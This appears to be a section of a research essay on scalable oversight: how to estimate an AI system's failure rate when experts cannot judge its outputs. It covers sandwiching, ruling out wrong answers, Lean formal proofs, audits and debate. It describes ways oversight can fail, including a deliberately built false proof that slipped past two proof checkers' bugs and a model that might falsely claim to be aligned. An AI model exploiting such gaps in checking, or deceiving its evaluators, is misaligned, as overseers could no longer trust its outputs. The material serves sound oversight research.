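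Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73% too, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the answers, and the worst scored 50%. The group is small, but the result suggests that seeing the answers moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards the model's accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model and a wider range of tasks, from science questions to detecting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5 points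 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

An evaluator may defer to a system without seeing its answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human intentions. The evaluator can guess what the model would say, and may be inclined to believe it because it is often right about other things.

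### Testing oversight where experts know the answer

Earlier results had been more hopeful. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model is better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, as people would have to with a system that outperformed everyone. Experts then score the results.

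In the 2022 experiment, participants chatted with a language model while answering four-option questions. Some were exam questions from MMLU. The others, from a test called QuALITY, were about stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
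| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group for doing better than the model without its help. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do on a task beyond all experts. When they combined the answers of the four people who took the exam with the model's help, confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

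Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants sent the model an average of 5.6 messages before a wrong answer to an exam question and 4.5 before a right one. The gap was larger in a replication. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people may send more messages about harder questions.

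A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam. If people knew some of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, their unaided score of 57% implies they knew about 43%. The model was right 57% of the time when asked directly. Copying it on the questions they didn't know would give 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 76%, close to their actual score of 75%. The calculation is generous because it assumes the model did as well on those questions as on the others. On the reading task, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so people probably did some checking there. Some asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

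The strategy works only when people know things that the model doesn't. If they know none of the answers, their accuracy with the model equals the model's accuracy.

Sandwiching experiments also need a source of correct answers. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts, but neither is available for a task that no expert can judge. A method that succeeds in such an experiment might still fail on harder tasks, and the experiment can't show whether it will.

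### Declining to answer

When experts admit that they can't judge some outputs, the developer at least learns how much is unknown. In a typical random sample of 1,000 outputs from the system described above, experts would label 700, find 35 failures and return 300 unlabelled. The failure rate of 5% among the labelled outputs applies only to outputs that experts can judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists several proposals, one of which is to ask annotators only easy questions. Failure rates measured that way would have the same limitation.

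If u is the unknown failure rate of the outputs that experts can't judge,

overall failure rate = 70% × 5% + 30% × u = 3.5% + 30% × u.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate can range from 3.5% to 33.5%. The width of this range equals the share of unresolved outputs, here 30%, as it did in the earlier range for indeterminate items. With a sample of 1,000, sampling error widens the range to roughly 2% to 36%.

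A larger random sample can remove the sampling error but can't narrow the range any further, because experts won't be able to judge about 30% of that sample either. Weighting outputs according to their chance of selection can correct for selective sampling, but it doesn't help here because the outputs that experts can't judge have no chance of getting a label.

The developer also can't assume that the system fails equally often on the two groups of outputs. Outputs that experts can't judge are probably harder, and the system may fail on them more often. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested what happens when an item's chance of getting a label depends on the quantity under study. In a simulation with house prices, expensive houses were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as cheaper ones to have a labelled price. None of the six methods, including prediction-powered inference and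 *PPI++*, remained valid.

*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) uses a program that classifies pictures of clothing to illustrate the problem. The aim was to estimate the program's errors on pictures rotated by 20 degrees, given an assumed limit on how much rotation could change the results. Labelling both original and rotated pictures made the estimate precise enough, but labelling only the originals did not, however many were labelled.

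Unlike the experts, the AI judge labels the difficult 30%. Suppose it flags 25% of them. If its earlier catch rate of 95% and false-alarm rate of 2% also hold there, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives u = (25 − 2)/(95 − 2), or about 25%, and the overall failure rate is 10.9%. If the judge catches half of the failures in the difficult group and its false-alarm rate is still 2%, the overall rate is 17.9%. If all its flags there are false alarms and the judge misses no failures, the overall rate is 3.5%.

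*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses labels from AI models to narrow ranges of this kind. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, the ranges became about 89% narrower on average. In the terms used here, the approach assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on whether experts can judge the output. That is hard to believe when an output is too difficult for experts to judge, because the judge may also make more errors on it. The developer can't test the assumption because there are no expert labels for those outputs.

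The range of 3.5% to 33.5% also depends on experts recognizing when they can't judge a task. If they confidently pass some failures that they don't understand, the true rate could be above 33.5%.

### Ruling out wrong answers

An expert who can't tell which answer is right may still be able to rule one out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but may be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such exclusions.

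Suppose that each question has K possible answers and that each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the right answer is in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones because the specialist was chosen at random.

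Now compare the exclusions with the system's answers. If the system is right, it never chose the excluded option. If it is wrong, it chose one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). Hence

share of questions where the system chose the excluded option = failure rate / (K − 1),

and the developer can recover the failure rate by multiplying that share by K − 1. Yin and colleagues write this in terms of accuracy, where q is the share of questions on which the system avoided the excluded option:

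accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

For example, suppose the developer has exclusions for 1,000 four-option questions and the system chose the excluded option on 80 of them. Its estimated failure rate is 3 × 8%, or 24%, and its estimated accuracy is (3 × 0.92) − 2, or 76%. No specialist had to know the answer to any of the questions.

Each exclusion carries less information than a full answer. The 95% margin in this example is about 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 1,000 known right answers. To get the same precision, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many exclusions as right answers, or about 3.6 times as many here. With 16 options and a system that is right 22% of the time, the factor would be about 65.

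If the developer asks one specialist per question on 1,000 four-option questions, the specialists will confirm their option in about 250 cases and exclude it in about 750. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the confirmations and the exclusions, giving more weight to the more precise one, which here reduces the margin to about 3.9 points.

The method was tested on four multiple-choice benchmarks, one of them with two ways of prompting the model, for a total of five tests. In four of these, the combined estimate was within 1 point of the accuracy on the full answer key. It missed by 5.6 points on GPQA, which had the smallest sample, but the estimate from right answers alone also missed by 4.7 points there. A program generated the exclusions from the answer keys, and no specialists took part. The results therefore confirm that the formula works when every exclusion is correct, but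 they don't show how well real specialists would do.

Yin and colleagues also used exclusions as a training signal for two programs that search for better ways to prompt and combine language models. The resulting systems beat manually designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. These gains may be somewhat inflated because, for each program, the paper reports the better result from two scoring rules, q itself and the accuracy calculated from it. Both rules rank candidates in the same order on the same questions, but one program's accuracy on science questions was 47.2% with one rule and 42.4% with the other, so chance probably plays a large part in the search.

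The estimate is unbiased only if exactly one option is right, every exclusion is correct, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one excluded.

Wrong exclusions can distort the estimate a lot because the formula multiplies them by K − 1. If 4% of exclusions rule out the right answer, a perfect system with ten options will appear to fail 9 × 4%, or 36%, of the time. An error rate of 4% is realistic for some annotators. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to pick a label that did not describe a picture, and 2.8% to 5.2% of their choices, depending on the dataset, were the correct label. Specialists may make fewer errors in their own fields, but their errors can also lower the estimate. In the four-option example, if specialists wrongly exclude the right answer on 4% of questions and the system also gets all of those questions wrong, the estimated failure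 rate is 20% instead of 24%.

The estimate also goes wrong when annotators choose which option to exclude, because they tend to choose an easy one. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues collected, people often excluded "airplane" and "automobile". A classifier that confuses cats with dogs would almost never choose those labels for a picture of a cat, so its errors would go unnoticed. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this only if every specialist answers. If specialists decline the difficult cases, the remaining exclusions will mostly be easy ones, and the system will look more accurate than it is.

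If the right answer isn't among the options, the system is always wrong, but the formula underestimates the failure rate. With four options, all four specialists would correctly say no, and the system would choose the excluded option a quarter of the time. The formula would then give a failure rate of 75% when the true rate is 100%.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task with a fixed set of answers, but suggest that some open-ended tasks can be converted into one. In debugging, for example, engineers can each say whether a fault comes from their own part of a product. This works if a single part causes the fault. But if two parts work correctly alone and fail together, every engineer can truthfully rule out their own part, and the set of answers doesn't include the right one.

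## What can anchor an estimate besides expert opinion?

A developer can correct the experts' labels the same way they correct the judge's, by comparing them with a more reliable source on a random sample of outputs. That source could be a computer-checked proof, an outcome that becomes known later, a deliberately planted error, a much longer expert audit, or an expert with AI help. Each of these removes some expert errors and leaves others.

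### Correcting the experts as well as the judge

Suppose the developer can buy the true label of an output, at a much higher price than an ordinary expert label. With true labels for a random sample,

two-stage estimate = (average of J over the many) + (average of H − J over the expert sample) + (average of T − H over the audited sample).

Over many repetitions, everything but the truth cancels:

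expected estimate = mean(J) + mean(H) − mean(J) + mean(T) − mean(H) = mean(T).

In the running example, the first two terms centre on 5.9%. The last term adds the 4.1 points by which the experts understate the failure rate, bringing the estimate to 10%.

The experts miss failures in 5% of outputs and raise false alarms in 0.9%, so the variance of T − H is 0.05 + 0.009 − 0.041², or about 0.057. With m audited outputs, the 95% margin of the third term alone is 1.96 × √(0.057/m), so keeping it to 2 points takes about 550 audited outputs. If those outputs are a separate random sample, the margin of the whole estimate is about 2.6 points. If the developer draws them from the 1,000 outputs the experts have already labelled, the margin of the whole estimate falls to about 1.6 points, because an expert error that lowers the second term then also raises the third.

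The developer would get an even better estimate by leaving these experts out. Correcting the judge directly with the 550 true labels gives a margin of about 1.3 points, because this judge tracks the truth more closely than the experts do and their labels mostly add noise. A separate weight on the expert term, chosen the same way as λ, would avoid this loss of precision. The middle stage is worth including when the experts' labels carry information about the truth that the judge's scores lack.

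The estimate is unbiased relative to the truth only if the audit is too. Otherwise, it centres on the failure rate the auditors would report. If the auditors still missed half of the hidden failures but made no other mistakes, the estimate would move to 7.5%.

The estimate also depends on which outputs are audited. Auditing only those on which the experts and the judge disagree (76 or 77 out of every 1,000 in the running example) would bring the estimate to 9.8%, because this judge catches nearly all the failures that the experts miss. If the judge caught only 10% of those failures, the same audit would leave the estimate at about 5.9%.

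### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the field where AI systems most clearly produce more than experts can read, and it has a check that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer does it. In Lean, the most popular software for this among mathematicians, a person or an AI system writes a theorem's statement and proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step.

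If the kernel accepts the code, the statement has a proof, regardless of what experts think. This check removes errors caused by slips, gaps in knowledge and shared professional habits. For example, even if every expert forgets a rule's condition, code that applies the rule will not pass unless the condition holds. A rejection is much less informative, since the original argument may be sound and the translation incomplete.

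Until recently, formal proof took too much work to anchor an estimate. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

The following month, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced formal versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% had a complete formal proof.

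OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. None of the three had Lean code, and a wrong sign is the kind of error that Lean's kernel catches. Leech and colleagues count another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

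The formalized manuscripts aren't a random sample of the release, so their record is weak evidence about the rest. To use formal proof as the audit in a two-stage estimate, someone would have to draw manuscripts at random and try to formalize each one, however hard that was. Any that couldn't be formalized would leave the estimate uncertain over a range as wide as their share of the sample, as do outputs that experts can't judge.

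A few weeks later, formal proof exposed errors by human experts. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to turn the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but the team also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record.

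The most substantial one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, according to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), dates the faulty argument to 1986 and names a group that contradicts one of its central claims. The formal proof avoids the problem by using a new theorem that the AI system proved for the purpose, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

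### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches the theorem they had in mind. Xena gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

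A mistake like that tends to come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one in stating Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is zero. Karazoupis used this subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers accepted the proof. In a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 equalled only one of them.

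Such mistakes are harder to rule out when the statement, including its definitions, is longer. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of one of OpenAI's October results, about the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error. The statement of Axiom's classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a key part of the list. Xena points out that the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof went through. A wrong definition would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem unprovable.

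Sometimes the formal statement is a different result from the paper's main theorem. Xena found this for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code proves a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who coded "has Lean code" as T = 0 would have mislabelled these papers as formally checked.

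A formal proof can also be correct when the text describing it is wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and conclude that the two don't correspond. A formal proof of the right statement settles the theorem, so the mismatch matters only to readers who want to know whether the written argument is valid. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This general result doesn't prevent a specialist from checking one nine-line statement.

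The kernel is a program, and it has had bugs. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had skipped a check in one unusual case. The false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, which had a different bug. Someone had constructed the proof so that the old nanoda accepted the part the kernel never inspected.

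This is a warning for anyone who relies on independent raters. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will almost never fail together on ordinary proofs, but a search for a proof that both accept can find one on which both fail. A third checker, lean4lean, had a more familiar kind of shared error. It had the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. One of them, which Claude wrote under close supervision, has been proved never to accept a contradiction (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes standard set theory is consistent. Very little room for error remains in checking a proof's steps, and most of the remaining risk is in the statement being proved. People still have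 to judge whether the statement matches its intended meaning, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

Few tasks can be stated as precisely as mathematical problems. A developer could ask for a proof that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, which would rule out one type of hidden failure. But a proof that the program is "secure" would first need a definition of security that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

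### Waiting for the outcome

Later events show whether some outputs were right. An attacker breaks into a program, a biopsy confirms or contradicts a diagnosis, or a forecast comes true. Such outcomes don't depend on what experts believe, so they can expose even mistakes that a whole profession shares.

However, outcomes reveal some failures more readily than others. A breach shows that a program had a flaw, but a program without a breach may still be flawed. If outcomes revealed every visible failure in the running example within a year, but only a tenth of the hidden ones, the estimated failure rate would be 5.5%, even lower than the experts' figure. Combining outcomes, which can prove failures, with formal proofs of soundness gives a range for the true rate. If 80% of the outputs were proven sound, for instance, the rate would lie between 5.5% and 20%.

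The outcome may also differ from what the developer wants to measure. For forty years, mathematicians could rely on the Unbalanced Group Theorem without trouble because it was true, even though the proof its referees had passed was invalid. The referees were right if a failure means a false theorem but wrong if it means an invalid argument, and later use of the theorem did not reveal the error.

Outcomes also depend on what people do with an output. When a doctor overrules a chatbot's dangerous advice, the patient comes to no harm and the advice looks safe. Outcomes can also take so long to appear that the developer has already replaced the system.

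### Planted errors

Instead of waiting, the developer can take outputs that are known to be sound, insert a flaw into each, mix them in with the experts' usual work and count how many the experts flag. T is 1 for these outputs because the developer inserted the flaws. The share flagged gives the catch rate that the Rogan-Gladen correction for experts was missing, without relying on the experts' own opinions about which outputs are flawed.

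But it is the catch rate for planted errors. The corrected failure rate would be 5.5% if the planted errors all resembled visible failures, as with any set of known failures that are all visible, and (5.9 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 54%, if they all resembled hidden ones. The expert labels are the same in both cases, and the planted errors are labelled perfectly.

A developer who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate can plant errors that are at least as hard to spot as the real ones. Experts should then catch at least as large a share of the real errors as of the planted ones, which is all the earlier upper limit requires. But the developer can't easily tell how hard the real errors are to spot, because the relevant ones are those that nobody has found. People also tend to plant flaws they can think of, which may be the ones their colleagues already look for. Experts who suspect a test may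 read more carefully than usual.

Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture, a good planted error, shows for certain that the six checkers don't test whether a statement means what it seems to mean. Karazoupis did not measure how often human reviewers would notice the trick. Showing them the statement among genuine ones would measure this, at least for tricks of this type.

### Much deeper audits

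In a deeper audit, better-qualified people spend far more time on each output, look things up, run the code and argue over the result. This removes most careless errors, and errors from gaps in knowledge that a reference work can fill. It is less effective against shared habits, because the auditors usually trained in the same profession as the experts they check. Epoch AI's mathematicians, for instance, had vetted their benchmark before an AI-assisted review led to changes in 42% of its problems.

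Auditing also takes a lot of time. If one audit took 20 hours, which is not extreme for complex technical work, 550 of them would take 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The auditors should label each output without seeing the expert's or the judge's verdict, because otherwise some of the errors they are meant to find will carry over into their labels.

The developer could check the auditors' labels against a better source. This would add another correction term, averaged over a still smaller sample, and the estimate would then centre on the better source's labels. However many terms the developer adds, the last one relies on labels that nobody has checked.

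### Experts with AI assistance

AI can also help the expert notice more. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In rater assistance, an AI system criticises the output or does part of the checking, and a person gives the final label. In hybridization, people and AI systems label outputs separately, and a rule determines whose label to use for each one, for example based on their confidence.

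In the running example, either could work very well. An assistant that pointed out a security flaw would make a hidden failure visible, and a rule that trusted the judge on programs that run would catch most of the failures that the experts miss. But Bridgers and colleagues warn that people can rely on AI too much or too little. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, for example, a list of things to check did not make people better at catching GPT-4's errors. To combine labels, the developer also has to know who is more accurate on which outputs. Confidence is a poor guide to this when experts are confidently wrong about hidden failures, so the developer needs true labels from another source to test the rule.

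Bridgers and colleagues also called humans "definitionally accurate". A commenter objected that this fails for hard problems, where people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with themselves. Bridgers replied that the phrase referred to values. An action that no human would endorse even under the best conditions can't be in line with human values, although people may still misjudge what their values imply. On that reading, the claim covers questions about house style but not questions about security flaws.

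The commenter then suggested that a capable enough AI system could predict what a human committee would decide, making the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without some human input. On factual questions, even a perfect prediction of the committee's verdict would include all of the committee's mistakes.

### Debate when people are systematically wrong

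In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them. The argument is meant to narrow to a point simple enough for the person to judge. In a 2025 post from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Hilton and Irving ask what happens if people are systematically wrong about some of those simple points.

Debate starts from an idealised procedure that splits a question into smaller and smaller ones until people can answer them. Running the procedure in full would take far too many human answers, so a debate follows only the parts in dispute. The model represents a person as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Asking the same question enough times can deal with random errors but not systematic ones, so a safe procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

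Hilton and Irving assume that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions drawn from some distribution, μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. In their modified debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

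If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim holds up under every set of errors of that size. The errors people actually make are one such set, so a winning claim can't depend on them. However, this requirement means that some true claims will lose.

One commenter thinks a great many will. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and μ covers all programs equally. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can mark them all, and Alice can win only if she can prove the answer without the human.

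The choice of μ creates another problem. The experts in the running example are wrong about 5.9% of all outputs but 90% of hidden failures. If μ is the ordinary mix of outputs, an ε of 6% covers their errors. But skilled debaters may steer towards unusual questions, and if most of these questions are like the hidden failures, people will answer most of them wrongly. Hilton and Irving point out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but the limit on human error remains an assumption under either choice of μ.

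Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether a given question is in the set, resetting it after each answer. Sampling questions from μ would show whether the copy claims that too many are in the set. The copy would need to have worked out its strategy in advance, which could be very hard, and Hilton and Irving are not sure how to build the strategy up gradually instead. They also haven't proved the result for debaters with limited computing power, which all real debaters have, though they expect some version of it to hold.

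Another commenter asked how to measure ε on questions that have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes give better answers, which would give some information about ε if μ is known. This is the same approach as the audited sample. In the running example, 550 audited outputs would put the experts' error rate at about 5.9%, give or take 2 points, if the auditors were right and the debate's questions were about ordinary outputs. Another suggestion in the reply was to raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. That value would depend on how much caution the developer can tolerate, and people's real error rate could be higher.
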